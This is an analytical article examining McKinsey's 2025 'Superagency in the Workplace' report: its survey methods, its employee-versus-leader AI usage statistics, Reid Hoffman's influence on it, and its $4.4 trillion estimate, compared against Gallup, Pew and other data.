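# McKinsey's "Superagency in the Workplace" (2025): its survey, its $4.4 trillion estimate and its case against leaders

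## What the report is and where the word "superagency" comes from

McKinsey's *Superagency in the workplace* is a report on how ready companies and their employees are for artificial intelligence. Hannah Mayer, Lareina Yee, Michael Chui and Roger Roberts wrote it, and the consulting firm published it on January 28, 2025. They wrote mainly for companies' most senior executives, though the report ends with questions for employees too. Their evidence comes from surveys of US employees and executives in October and November 2024, a smaller comparison with five other countries, and interviews.

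Most of the survey questions concern generative AI, which produces text, images, code or other content and is usually built on large models trained on broad data. ChatGPT is the best-known example. The report often shortens "gen AI" to "AI", so its statements can sound broader than the questions they are based on. It describes the technology of January 2025, when OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 were current models.

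"Superagency in the Workplace" makes its argument in five chapters. It begins with how quickly AI has improved in two years: models reason better, can carry out tasks by themselves, and handle sound and images as well as text. It then argues that employees have kept up with these changes better than their leaders realize, and that many want more training. About half of employees worry about inaccuracy and cybersecurity, but they trust their own employer more than other organizations to get AI right, and the report treats that trust as permission for leaders to move quickly. Most companies are still running small pilots that speed up single tasks, and the report warns that they risk losing ground to bolder rivals. The final chapter identifies leadership rather than technology as the obstacle and tells executives to reorganize their companies around AI. According to the introduction, 92 percent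 of companies plan to invest more in AI over the next three years, but only 1 percent of leaders call their companies mature. Maturity is the top step of McKinsey's five-step scale, where generative AI fundamentally changes how work is done and drives substantial business outcomes. McKinsey puts the long-term opportunity at $4.4 trillion.

McKinsey & Company sells management advice to companies and governments. It also has an economics research arm, the McKinsey Global Institute (MGI), set up in July 1990. According to McKinsey's *MGI has aided decision making on critical issues* (2023), the institute's purpose was to help the firm understand economic, political and social issues with important consequences for clients. McKinsey issued the superagency report under its own name rather than MGI's, and filed it on its website with the work of McKinsey Digital, its technology practice. Two of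 the report's authors have held posts at MGI. McKinsey's *At the Edge podcast* page describes Yee as a director of the institute, and in 2023 the firm listed Chui as an MGI partner. McKinsey also issued the earlier study on which the trillion-dollar figure is based, *The economic potential of generative AI* (2023), under its own name, and credited "the firm's researchers" when announcing it.

### Hoffman and Beato's book

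The word "superagency" comes from a book that went on sale the same day as the report. *Superagency* (Hoffman and Beato, 2025) makes an optimistic case for AI in eleven chapters, none of whose titles mentions the workplace. Reid Hoffman cofounded LinkedIn and is now a venture capitalist. Greg Beato writes about technology and culture.

Hoffman and Beato define human agency as a person's capacity to choose, act independently and so influence the course of their own life. In passages that TIME quotes, they describe two ways AI can add to it. Someone learning a language might work closely with an AI, while someone who wants a lower energy bill might let an AI run the house by itself, responding to prices and the weather. Hoffman and Beato count both as gains in agency because the AI helps a person toward an outcome they want. That test is harder to apply in a company, where the employer usually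 sets the goal, than at home, where whoever sets the goal also lives with the result.

Much of their case is historical. In the book's introduction, which the podcast host Rufus Griscom printed in *What Could Possibly Go Right?* on publication day, Hoffman recalls the alarm that greeted the printing press, the telephone and the car. In 1961 labor experts warned that automation would add to the "permanently unemployed"; Hoffman notes that US unemployment is lower now than it was then. He concludes that societies do better by steering a technology than by trying to stop it. In his view, billions of people should have access to AI early and developers should correct course as they learn, an approach OpenAI calls "iterative deployment".

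Kirkus Reviews called the ideas in the book *Superagency* "industry-friendly" and gave as an example permissionless innovation, the principle that companies may try new products without first asking a regulator. The reviewer objected in particular to a passage that compares rules for language models to laws against robbery, which lower the risk of a mugging without removing it, because the two domains are very different and have distinct risks and regulatory problems. The review is only one paragraph long and doesn't discuss the book's longer historical cases. But its complaint about loose comparison is also relevant to McKinsey's report, which opens by likening AI to the steam engine and later likens it to the early internet.

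### From a critical mass to a single worker

Superagency, in Hoffman and Beato's sense, happens to a society. *Superagency* defines it as what happens when "a critical mass of individuals, personally empowered by AI", starts to work at levels that "compound through society". Reid Hoffman's website similarly says that widespread empowerment follows when "millions of people get simultaneous access to a breakthrough technology". Both versions require many people to have the technology, and in both the gains spill over to others. A reviewer of *Superagency* gives the modest example of a blogger who uses AI to improve a post, which also makes it clearer for readers who may never have used AI.

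McKinsey's glossary entry for superagency first describes individuals whom AI has empowered to be more creative and productive, and then the benefit to everyone else. The first chapter also emphasizes the individual user, describing people and machines in "a state of superagency that increases personal productivity and creativity". The wider meaning appears occasionally, for instance in a sidebar on how AI could make career coaching or tax advice available to people who couldn't afford them before. The main argument makes little use of it, because it concerns what happens inside a firm.

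The narrower meaning probably came from an idea McKinsey already had, rather than from a misreading of the book. When McKinsey promoted its 2023 study, Yee said that generative AI gives people "superpowers" by automating routine tasks so that workers can be more productive and do more interesting work. McKinsey later applied Hoffman's word to this idea, and its use of the word has since moved further from the book. McKinsey's *How people and technology can achieve more together* treats superagency as something an organization builds by embedding AI in everyday workflows, fostering trust and teaching people to work with AI systems.

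If superagency is a gain in agency, a study of it should measure whether workers have more say over their work than before. McKinsey asked employees how much they use generative AI, how they feel about it and what support they get, and it asked executives about investment, obstacles and revenue. It reports nothing on whether employees can decide which tasks to give to AI or refuse to use a tool. It therefore counts employees who use AI for a third of the day the same way whether they chose to or a manager insisted on it.

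A few of the questions come close. McKinsey asked employees whether they give feedback on AI tools and whether they would like to help design them. It also found that 48 percent of executives would involve nontechnical staff early in a tool's development. But McKinsey treats this involvement as a way to get tools that people will want to use. Employees were lukewarm about it on those terms, with 29 percent saying that helping to develop the tools would make them use generative AI more day to day. The survey doesn't establish whether they would value being involved for its own sake.

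In the introduction that Griscom printed, Hoffman asks what becomes of human agency once AI systems can replace people entirely, and whether it would be wise to slow down. He answers that people protect their agency by taking part in how the technology develops, which requires more urgency. When TIME asked how workers could get a voice in the way their employers deploy AI, Hoffman told employees to start using the tools, so that they know what they are talking about, and then to discuss with colleagues and managers what the tools should and should not do. He also warned that companies could use AI agents to monitor productivity, which would make for bad corporate cultures, and said the aim should be AI "that's for you and by you, versus on you".

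This answer is more political than anything in McKinsey's survey, because Hoffman acknowledged that the same software can serve an employee or be used to watch one. Experience with a tool makes employees better informed when they talk to management, but it doesn't oblige management to listen, and he named no mechanism that would.

### How independent the report is

McKinsey states that the research was independent and unsponsored, but also says that the book "prompted" it. The report's acknowledgments include thanks to Hoffman for working sessions and to the book's publisher. TIME reported that McKinsey had released the report to coincide with the book.

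Hoffman has a large financial stake in AI's success. According to the book's introduction, Hoffman has sat on Microsoft's board since 2017, led the first investment round in OpenAI's for-profit arm in 2019, served on OpenAI's board until early 2023, and cofounded Inflection AI, which makes a chatbot called Pi. Hoffman has made other AI investments through the venture firm Greylock, and also gives money to Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, which McKinsey thanks for feedback on the report.

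Hoffman writes in the introduction that some people will say these roles create an incentive to talk up AI's benefits and play down its dangers. He argues that the opposite is true. He says he invested because he believes AI can do great good, and that seeing the progress firsthand has strengthened that belief. This is a fair defense against a charge of insincerity but a weaker one against a charge of bias, since sincere investors also profit from enthusiasm.

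Hoffman influenced the report's framing, but there is no sign that he influenced the survey results. McKinsey took from the book its optimistic question about what could go right and its four groups of attitudes toward AI, which it used to sort employees. For the steam-engine comparison in the report's first sentence, the footnote cites Yee's interview with Hoffman, an AI investor, on McKinsey's podcast *Gen AI* rather than a work of economic history. Quotations from the heads of OpenAI, Microsoft, Alphabet, Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear between the paragraphs, alongside two from Hoffman. The captions to Hoffman's quotations mention LinkedIn, Inflection AI and Greylock but not his seat on Microsoft's board.

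McKinsey's own interest probably matters more than Hoffman's. "Unsponsored" means that no outside party paid for the research, but the firm still has a stake in what executives do after reading it. McKinsey's post announcing the 2023 study also described its 1,500 data scientists and engineers and a new suite of products for companies that want to scale up AI. The superagency report ends by recommending Rewired, McKinsey's own framework for corporate transformation. A finding that the technology works, employees are willing and leaders need to reorganize is convenient for a firm that advises leaders on reorganizing. The finding shouldn't be dismissed for that reason, but the steps from the data to the diagnosis deserve a close look.

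### What others did with it

The report spread quickly, mostly through its headline. The law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *Superagency in the workplace* (2025), has the same date as the report and repeats without comment the claim that leaders are the biggest barrier.

McKinsey then turned the material into *AI in Action*, a series of four learning modules hosted by Hoffman and Yee. The series describes both itself and the report as inspired by Hoffman's book. In the first module, Hoffman compares the emotional intelligence of two chatbots. He says that if a user asks how to console a friend whose pet has died, ChatGPT might list five things to do, whereas Pi would help the user think about what that particular friend needs. Pi is a product of Inflection AI, Hoffman's own company. The module identifies him as a cofounder of the company but cites no test to support his comparison.

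OpenAI's guide for company leaders, *Staying ahead in the age of AI*, links to the report to support its statement that nearly half of employees "lack the training and support needed" to adopt generative AI with confidence. McKinsey's exhibit on support shows a milder problem, with 22 percent of US employees reporting minimal support or none, 44 percent reporting moderate to significant support, and 29 percent saying they are fully supported. The report better supports the guide's claim that employees rank training first. Formal training topped the list of measures that would increase their daily use, at 48 percent, though better integration into existing workflows was close behind at 45 percent.

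In the same chapter, OpenAI advises companies to set targets for employees' engagement with AI and to link that engagement directly to performance evaluations and career growth. In McKinsey's survey, only 22 percent of employees said that targets tied to generative AI use would lead them to use it more, the lowest figure for any of the eight measures listed.

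## How the survey found that employees use AI more than leaders think

McKinsey's claim that employees are ahead of their leaders depends mostly on one survey question about when employees would use generative AI for more than 30 percent of their daily tasks ("heavy use" for short). Executives answered about employees, and employees answered about themselves.

### Who answered

McKinsey surveyed 3,613 employees and 238 C-suite executives (a company's most senior managers) in October and November 2024. According to Practical Ecommerce's *Charts* (2025), 81 percent of respondents were in the United States and the rest in Australia, India, New Zealand, Singapore and the United Kingdom. The US share was higher among employees (3,002, or about five in six) than among executives (118, or just under half). The report's main findings, including the perception gap, come from the US respondents alone.

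The other 120 executives were spread over five countries. Only six were in Singapore, so one changed answer would move that country's result by 17 percentage points. McKinsey still describes executives in India and Singapore as "especially bullish" about adopting AI early.

The US sample isn't a cross-section of American workplaces either. All 118 executives worked for companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue, and the employees worked in office roles such as business development, finance, marketing, product management, sales and technology. AI use is unusually common in these jobs. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) used a national survey of US workers and found the highest adoption in management and professional occupations, especially business, finance and computing, and the lowest in personal service occupations. McKinsey's employee figures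 are therefore a poor guide to AI use among nurses, drivers or shop assistants.

McKinsey doesn't disclose how it recruited respondents, whether it weighted their answers, or the full wording of its questions. Recruitment matters because people who agree to take a survey about AI may be more enthusiastic about it than their colleagues. Without the recruitment details, it's also unclear whether any of the employees worked for the executives' companies. McKinsey acknowledges that respondents may not have distinguished generative AI from other kinds. A salesperson whose software ranks customers automatically could count as a heavy user without having opened a chatbot. Executives could make the same mistake about their staff, so it's hard to say whether the confusion widens or narrows the gap.

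### Where "three times" and "twice" come from

The second exhibit in McKinsey's report gives the answers of both US groups.

| When employees will use generative AI for more than 30 percent of daily tasks | Executives, about employees (%) | Employees, about themselves (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Already do | 4 | 13 |
| Within a year | 16 | 34 |
| In one to five years | 56 | 37 |
| In more than five years | 11 | 5 |
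| Never | 10 | 7 |
| Not sure | 3 | 4 |

The "three times" figure comes from the top row, where the ratio is 13 to 4. In the top two rows combined, 47 percent of employees and 20 percent of executives expected heavy use within a year, a ratio McKinsey rounds down to "twice".

Even at face value, the disagreement is mostly about timing, because the difference shrinks over a longer period. With the third row included, 84 percent of employees and 76 percent of executives expected heavy use within five years. Few executives doubted that the change would come, and more than half expected it in one to five years.

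### What the 4 percent measures

McKinsey writes that executives "estimate that only 4 percent of employees" are heavy users of AI. According to the exhibit's labels, however, 4 percent is the share of executives who said that employees already use AI heavily. The labels are more likely to be right, because the executives' answers add up to 100 percent and include 3 percent for "not sure," which only makes sense as a share of executives.

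Suppose an executive runs a company with 10,000 office workers and knows from good internal data that 1,300 of them, or 13 percent, are heavy users. McKinsey asks when employees will reach that level. The executive thinks of the 8,700 who haven't and answers "in one to five years". The executive knows the true figure and has given a sensible answer about employees in general, but in McKinsey's exhibit it counts toward the finding that leaders underestimate their staff. If all 118 executives were as well informed and reasoned the same way, the top row would show zero percent for executives against 13 percent for employees.

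Dividing 13 by 4 therefore compares a share of employees with a share of executives, so the result doesn't measure how far off leaders' estimates are. To measure that, McKinsey would have needed to ask each executive what percentage of their employees were heavy users, and to survey employees at the same companies. Leaders may well underestimate their employees' use, but McKinsey can't show that from the answers to this question.

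McKinsey has published three accounts of the chart's 4 percent figure. The text of its later *Leaders underestimate employees’ AI use* repeats that leaders estimated that 4 percent of employees were heavy users. The image description on the same page gives 4 percent as the share of C-suite respondents who "reported already using gen AI", which would make it a figure for the executives' own use. That description, which McKinsey produced with the help of an AI writing tool, is probably a mistake, since the chart's headline is about what leaders expect of employees. The image description in the full report matches the chart's labels and gives 4 percent as the share of executives who thought employees were already heavy users.

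The report's introduction changes the finding in two further ways. According to the introduction, the number of employees who expect AI to "replace" 30 percent of their work within a year is three times what leaders suppose. But the threefold ratio is for current use, and the ratio for the next year is 47 to 20, or a little over two. The exhibit also measures the use of AI for tasks, not the replacement of work. An accountant who drafts every client letter with a chatbot and then corrects it is using AI, but still has the job of writing the letters. The second chapter repeats "replace" and raises the amount to "at least a third" of employees' work.

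### Five executives

The 4 percent also comes from very few people. If the responses were unweighted, it represents five of the 118 executives, since no other whole number rounds to 4 percent. The ratio would have been nearly four with one fewer executive in that group and about two and a half with one more.

If the 118 were a random sample of executives at large US companies, the 95 percent confidence interval around that 4 percent would run from roughly 2 to 9 percent. The employees' 13 percent represents about 390 people and has a margin of error of only about one percentage point. Dividing 13 by each end of the executives' range gives ratios from about one and a half to more than six. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since even 9 percent is below 13, but the headline ratio of three is imprecise.

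The comparison for the coming year is more reliable. About 24 executives expected heavy use within a year or said it was already happening, which gives a range of about 14 to 28 percent and a ratio between roughly 1.7 and 3.3. All these ranges assume random sampling, but McKinsey doesn't describe how it recruited respondents, so the real uncertainty could be larger.

### How much workers were using AI

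Other surveys suggest that the employees' 13 percent is plausible. From October 7 to 13, 2024, as McKinsey's survey was getting under way, Pew Research Center (2025) asked American workers to think of the tasks in their job and say "how much of your work is done with AI". Two percent said all or most of it, and 14 percent said some. Pew didn't define "some", so its answers can't be matched exactly to McKinsey's 30 percent threshold. McKinsey's 13 percent would be high for the whole workforce, because nearly everyone who told Pew "some" would have to be above that threshold, but it is easier to believe for office workers.

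Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, found similar levels by asking how often people use it. In late 2024, 27 percent of employed respondents had used generative AI for work in the previous week, and 10 percent had used it every workday. Someone who relies on AI for a third of their daily tasks presumably uses it nearly every day, so 10 percent is a rough upper limit on heavy use across all occupations. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, summarized survey results from November 2024 in *Frequent Generative AI Users Report Saving Hours Weekly at Work* (2025). Nearly a third of the people who used generative AI at work did so for more than an hour a day, which comes to about 9 percent of workers.

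McKinsey's 30 percent threshold counts tasks, and AI can help with a task in a few minutes, so a worker could pass it with an hour of use, an eighth of a normal working day. Nobody can convert the 30 percent into time without knowing how respondents counted their tasks. Someone who checks the wording of ten emails with a chatbot may count ten tasks or one.

The employees' forecast was much less accurate than their account of the present. Their answers implied that 47 percent of them would be heavy users by late 2025. In the fourth quarter of 2025, the polling company Gallup found that 19 percent of employees in jobs that can be done remotely used AI daily, and 40 percent used it at least a few times a week. These jobs are the closest match in Gallup's data to McKinsey's office roles. Gallup also asks about AI in general, which should make its figures higher than those for generative AI alone.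 Even if every daily user had been a heavy user, the share would have been less than half of what the surveyed employees predicted.

Use among all US workers has grown steadily since then. Gallup's *AI Use at Work Rises* (Kemp, 2025) compares an August 2025 survey of 23,068 employees with the quarter before. *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp, 2026) gives the figures for the second quarter of 2026, and Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives those for August 2026.

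| Gallup survey | Use AI at work at least a few times a year (%) | At least a few times a week (%) | Daily (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | 40 | 19 | 8 |
| August 2025 | 45 | 23 | 10 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 52 | 30 | 15 |
| August 2026 | 53 | 32 | 16 |

Daily use doubled in a little over a year, which is fast for a workplace technology, but it is still well below the employees' expectations. Lin reports that in Pew's surveys, the share of workers doing "some" of their work with AI rose from 14 to 19 percent between October 2024 and September 2025, but the share doing all or most of it stayed at 2 percent.

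This outcome favors the executives. In late 2024 most of them expected heavy use to be one to five years away, and two years later that still looks reasonable. The employees' earlier dates, which McKinsey presents as evidence that they are ready for AI, now look more like a sign of enthusiasm.

Much of the use of AI at work is still light. TechInformed reports that economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found that 43 percent of US workers used AI on the job in January and February 2026, and that this use took up 5.2 percent of all work hours. If users and nonusers work similar hours, the average user spends about 12 percent of their working time with AI, or roughly an hour a day. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, estimate from workers' own reports that generative AI saved 2.2 percent of all work hours in the first quarter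 of 2026, up from 1.6 percent a year earlier.

Adoption is also uneven among people who do the same work. Bick and colleagues call it "widespread but shallow" because workers in many occupations use generative AI, but in most of those occupations fewer than half do. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), a survey of 1,106 employed adults, covered ten kinds of task. Among the people who do each task, the share using AI for it ranged from 25 percent for maintaining records to 57 percent for the most AI-assisted task. An executive asked about "employees" has to reduce this variation to one answer.

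### Leaders who use AI more than their staff

In surveys that ask people about their own AI use, leaders report using it more than other employees do. In the fourth quarter of 2025, Gallup found that 69 percent of leaders used AI at work at least a few times a year, compared with 55 percent of managers and 40 percent of individual contributors (employees who manage nobody). The gap has widened since 2023. Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* (2026) reports that the share of leaders who use AI at least a few times a week rose from 17 percent in 2023 to 51 percent in the second quarter of 2026, while the share of individual contributors who do so rose from 9 to 26 percent.

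Gallup attributes part of the difference to the type of work. Leaders mostly have desk jobs, where AI is easier to use, while individual contributors include people who stock shelves or care for patients. A comparison limited to office staff would probably show a smaller gap. In McKinsey's own survey, 99 percent of executives reported some familiarity with generative AI tools, compared with 94 percent of employees.

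Gallup's result and McKinsey's can both be true, because Gallup asked leaders about their own AI use, while McKinsey asked them about their employees' use. A chief executive who uses a chatbot every morning may still have little idea how much several thousand employees use AI, and could even assume that few of them use it as much. The samples also differ, since Gallup's includes leaders at organizations of any size, whereas McKinsey's US executives all ran very large companies, where many layers of management separate them from most staff.

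Employees may also conceal their use. For *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026), Xia, Constantinides and colleagues interviewed 19 knowledge workers between December 2024 and January 2025, shortly after McKinsey's survey closed. They found that workers saw the ability to remove signs of AI from their output as proof of their own expertise. A leader who sees only the finished document would then miss much of the AI use behind it. The interviews can't show how common this is, because the researchers recruited only people who already used generative AI for work at least weekly. But they suggest a plausible reason why leaders might underestimate use, even though McKinsey's question doesn't show that they do.

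Leaders do seem to know more than their staff about official adoption. The Decoder's *Nearly half of US workers now use AI on the job* reports that in Gallup's August 2025 survey, only 7 percent of executives didn't know whether their organization had implemented AI, compared with 26 percent of individual contributors. But leaders can know that the company has bought a tool without knowing who uses it, or who uses a personal account instead.

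McKinsey's survey compares employees' use of generative AI with what their leaders expected. The report gives no figure for how much the 118 executives used it themselves, so it doesn't show which group used it more.

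## The claim that leaders, not employees, hold AI back

McKinsey concludes that employees are ready for AI and that leaders are the biggest obstacle to using it widely. Employees already know the tools and, on McKinsey's reading, use them more than their leaders assume. They want to learn more, and ranked formal training first among the measures that would get them to use AI more. 71 percent also trust their employer to get AI right. Yet executives were 2.4 times as likely to name employee readiness as a barrier as to name poor alignment among leaders, and 47 percent of executives said their own company was developing and releasing generative AI tools too slowly. If employees are willing and the company is slow, McKinsey reasons, the people who set its pace must be responsible. In its later learning series, McKinsey complains that leaders "are not steering fast enough".

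McKinsey considers only employees and leaders as possible obstacles to AI. Even if employees are ready, leaders may not be what holds a company back, because cost, unreliable output and old software could also slow it down. The executives' answers don't support McKinsey's claim either, since they pointed to employees more often than to themselves. McKinsey treats this as a mistake, which is reasonable only if employees really are ready.

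### Whether employees are ready

Most of McKinsey's evidence shows that employees are willing to use AI, which doesn't mean they are ready to. The 94 percent who reported some familiarity with generative AI could include people who have tried ChatGPT a few times. Demand for training can show a lack of skill as well as interest. An accountant who asks for a course on checking a chatbot's summaries wants to use AI but may not yet know how to do it safely. The 71 percent who trust their employer to be careful with AI haven't agreed that it should hurry, and some of them might answer differently if it did.

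Surveys from 2026 suggest that many employees do lack skills. Most workers use AI only for basic tasks, even when they have broad access to it, according to Human Resources Director's *Most employees still use AI at beginner level* (2026). *Workforce readiness declines despite strong AI adoption, report finds* (Tilo, 2026) reports that fewer organizations now believe their workforce is ready. Only 20 percent of the 197 senior executives surveyed by the research firm Gartner in December 2025 thought their workforce was truly ready for AI, IT-Online reports. Those executives could be underrating their staff, as McKinsey says its own respondents did. But many employees also described themselves as unprepared in Oliver Wyman Forum's *AI-Ready Employees Are Surging Ahead, But Most Are Not Prepared*, and those who felt prepared were four times more likely to report higher productivity.

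McKinsey's best defense is that leaders are responsible for the missing skills. Employees usually can't pay for their own training or rewrite a process that crosses three departments, whereas executives can. PwC's *Companies risk losing their most AI-savvy employees while leaving majority behind* (2026) warns that access to learning is falling while AI use grows, and employers largely control that access. On this reading, calling leaders the barrier means that they have the power to remove it. That is probably true, but it would be true of almost any problem inside a company, including a small budget or an outdated database, so it doesn't help an executive decide which one to fix.

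McKinsey's figure for skill gaps also comes from very few people. About 55 of the 118 US executives called their company's pace too slow, and 46 percent of those, or about 25 people, gave "talent skill gaps" as a reason. Melendez (2025), in *McKinsey Report Finds Employees Moving Faster with AI Than Leaders*, correctly describes the 46 percent as a share of those who found the pace too slow, but a later chapter of McKinsey's report appears to apply it to leaders in general. The word "talent" is ambiguous too. An executive might choose that answer because the company can't hire enough engineers to build AI tools, or because its sales staff write poor prompts. Only the second reason concerns employee readiness in McKinsey's sense.

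### Four attitudes toward AI

The four attitude groups that McKinsey took from Hoffman's book show more of what US employees want.

| Group | Share of employees (%) | View of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomer | 39 | Optimistic; wants to work with the company on responsible uses |
| Gloomer | 37 | More skeptical; wants AI closely monitored |
| Zoomer | 20 | Wants AI deployed quickly with few guardrails |
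| Doomer | 4 | Fundamentally negative |

McKinsey counts Bloomers and Zoomers, 59 percent of employees, as optimists and the other 41 percent as apprehensive. But people can want AI watched closely and still expect good things from it. McKinsey's exhibit suggests that about four in five Gloomers expect a net benefit. Those Gloomers would make up about 30 percent of all employees, so if nearly all Bloomers and Zoomers also expect a benefit, only about one employee in ten doesn't.

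This supports McKinsey's claim that employees are willing, but not its call for speed. Bloomers and Gloomers make up about three-quarters of the employees surveyed, and both groups want some care taken, through either cooperation with the company or close monitoring. Only the Zoomers, one employee in five, are in effect asking their leaders to go faster.

### Maturity and returns

The 1 percent of executives who called their company mature were one person out of 118. Even if the 118 were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 5 percent. Maturity was rare either way, but this is weak evidence about leadership, because McKinsey's definition is so demanding that very few large companies would have met it two years after ChatGPT's release, even with excellent leaders.

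Executives reported better returns than the maturity figure would lead one to expect. Nineteen percent said generative AI had raised revenue by more than 5 percent, 39 percent said it had raised revenue by 1 to 5 percent, and 36 percent saw no change. McKinsey treats the 19 percent as disappointing, but at companies this large, a 5 percent rise means $50 million a year or more. It would be remarkable for nearly a fifth of them to gain that much so early, and some executives may have credited AI with growth that had other causes. Eighty-seven percent expected generative AI to raise revenue within three years.

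In McKinsey's yearly global AI survey, respondents instead report AI's effect on profit, measured as earnings before interest and taxes (EBIT). Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues (2025) found that 39 percent of respondents saw some effect on their whole organization's EBIT. A year later the share was 37 percent, which Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, call essentially unchanged. Only about 6 percent attributed at least 5 percent of EBIT to AI and also described its impact as significant. These figures aren't a continuation of the 2024 results, because the yearly survey covers companies of all sizes around the world and people at every level. But the 2025 and 2026 figures are comparable with each other, and they show no progress on profit while the share of AI-using organizations that were scaling AI across the enterprise rose from 38 to 44 percent.

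Individual workers reported far more success. In the 2026 survey, 80 percent said AI had improved their own productivity, and executives and their staff gave similar answers. McKinsey sees the gap between individual and organizational results as a sign that organizations are wasting their workers' gains. In *Four perspectives on what matters now in AI*, McKinsey says that what comes next depends on the choices leaders make.

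### Other reasons why profits haven't followed

The personal gains may be small. Someone who saves ten minutes a day can truthfully report higher productivity and so be counted in the 80 percent. Bick, Blandin and Deming's estimate that generative AI saved 2.2 percent of US work hours in early 2026 fits this explanation. A gain of that size could easily go unnoticed in a company's accounts, however good its leaders are.

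Employees also have to put the time they save to good use. McKinsey's *From adoption to impact* describes employees who work faster but spend the spare time on projects that interest them rather than on the company's priorities. Even an employee who works hard on the right things may not raise profits. If a lawyer drafts a contract in three hours instead of four but the client still takes two weeks to approve it, the deal closes no sooner. Accenture, another consulting firm, blames this sort of mismatch. According to ITPro, it found that companies were changing their processes more slowly than they were adopting AI, and that many AI strategies failed to modernize the underlying computer systems. Changing a workflow is a job for leaders, so this explanation overlaps with McKinsey's. But replacing an old computer system can take years, even when leaders want to move quickly.

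Cost is a limit that depends less on leadership, since even well-led companies have to pay for AI. One respondent in five told Tinkoff and colleagues that operating costs had constrained their organization's use of AI. The high performers, the 6 percent with large and significant gains, reported this problem with software coding agents about three times as often as other organizations, probably because they use AI more.

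Reliability was a serious concern in 2024, when about half of the employees McKinsey surveyed worried about inaccuracy. Insurance executives who delay a tool because it misreads claims aren't being timid. But errors have become a weaker explanation for AI's limited effect on profits. AI models improved a great deal between the 2025 and 2026 surveys, yet the share of companies reporting an effect on profits stayed flat. If errors had been the main obstacle, that share should have risen. This supports McKinsey's view that companies have to change too.

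### Comparing companies

A direct test of the claim would compare companies with better and worse leaders to see which gained more from AI. McKinsey reports no such comparison from its 2024 survey. It says its research also drew on interviews with chief executives and internal experts, and it describes the work as independent. Interviews can explain better than a questionnaire why a project stalled, but they don't replace the comparison. The internal experts also presumably include consultants who sell the kind of transformation that the report's last chapter recommends.

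McKinsey's more recent surveys come closer to testing this claim. Tinkoff and colleagues found that high performers were twice as likely as other organizations to say their senior leaders showed commitment to AI. Nearly three-quarters of high performers had fundamentally redesigned workflows because of AI, compared with a quarter of the rest.

That difference is large, but most organizations that redesigned their workflows, as McKinsey recommends, were not high performers. The survey included 92 high performers and 1,429 other respondents. Ignoring the survey's weighting, roughly 70 high performers and 360 others had redesigned their workflows, so only about one in six organizations that did so was a high performer. Among organizations that hadn't, about one in 45 was.

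*From adoption to impact* tests the diagnosis more directly. McKinsey surveyed 750 people between February and April 2026, according to Open Magazine's *AI Value Lies in Reinvention, Not Just Adoption* (2026). Among leaders at companies that were automating whole processes, 35 percent of those whose leadership team was highly fluent in AI reported real value for the enterprise, compared with 9 percent of the others. Support for individuals mattered about as much, with 30 percent of leaders at those companies reporting such value if they got the training they needed, compared with 9 percent if they didn't. McKinsey calculates that, across the whole survey, organizational readiness accounts for 48 percent of the difference between leaders who report value and those who don't, and personal readiness accounts for 25 percent.

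These results favor the claim that leaders hold AI back, but the same people rated both the leadership and the project outcomes. An operations chief whose AI project succeeded will probably remember the leadership team as fluent and committed, while one whose project failed may blame colleagues who never understood the technology. Success can also create commitment, since executives like to be seen backing projects that work. To rule out these explanations, McKinsey would need to measure leadership before the projects started and take the results from company accounts.

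In the same survey, 70 percent of respondents felt personally prepared to use AI, but only 27 percent of leaders thought their organization was ready. McKinsey concludes that employees are adapting faster than the institutions they work in. However, 608 of the 750 respondents were executives, senior leaders or middle managers, so most of those who felt prepared were executives or managers too. Even if all 142 other respondents had felt prepared, they would have accounted for only 19 of the 70 percentage points.

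McKinsey also set a much higher bar for organizations than for individuals. People counted as prepared if they felt supported, capable and willing to work differently. To count as prepared, organizations had to be ready for the staffing and cultural changes needed to become an "agentic enterprise", one built around AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Even among leaders who said their company had already reinvented its work around AI, 44 percent said it wasn't ready for those changes.

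Microsoft reached nearly the same diagnosis with a far larger sample. For its *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report*, a research firm surveyed 20,000 knowledge workers in ten countries from February to April 2026. Microsoft concludes that "people are ready" but the systems around them are not. It attributes 67 percent of AI's reported impact to organizational factors such as culture and support from managers, and 32 percent to individual mindset and behavior. Because these figures add up to 99 percent, they are almost certainly shares of the impact that Microsoft's statistical model could explain, and they don't show how much of the total that was. As in McKinsey's survey, respondents judged both their workplace and AI's benefits.

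The survey also excluded people who never used AI at work, which removed many of those least likely to be ready. Even so, Microsoft's own breakdown only weakly supports its slogan. Only 10 percent of these AI users had strong skills in an organization that wasn't prepared to use them, and 5 percent had weak skills in an organization that was ready. Both were strong in 19 percent of cases and weak in 16 percent, and about half of the users fell in between. Skills and support mostly go together, so a company that blames only its leaders or only its employees will usually overlook problems on the other side.

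### What leaders don't see

The 2026 surveys better support a narrower complaint, that leaders think conditions in their own companies are better than they are. Hale (2026), in *Many businesses are deploying AI faster than they're preparing employees*, reports that business leaders feel prepared for AI while employees feel they lack education and guidance. In Microsoft's survey, 81 percent of leaders felt safe suggesting new ways of working with AI, compared with 67 percent of employees, and 78 percent of leaders said their managers make room for experiments, compared with 59 percent of employees. Only 26 percent of all AI users in the survey said their leadership was clearly and consistently aligned on AI.

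Part of the reason may be that AI is less pleasant to work with for less senior employees. Tinkoff and colleagues asked about strains such as stress, mental fatigue and pressure to take on more work. They found that 47 percent of middle managers and individual contributors had experienced at least one, compared with 31 percent of executives and senior managers. An executive who judges by personal experience would underestimate those strains, and pushing everyone to move faster could make them worse.

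## Where the $4.4 trillion comes from and what it measures

McKinsey tells leaders to hurry partly because it estimates that $4.4 trillion is at stake. That figure is the top of a range, $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year, from McKinsey's *The economic potential of generative AI*, published in June 2023. The superagency report reuses the figure, and its 2024 survey didn't affect it. Three of the four superagency authors (Yee, Chui and Roberts) also worked on the 2023 study.

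### Sixty-three use cases

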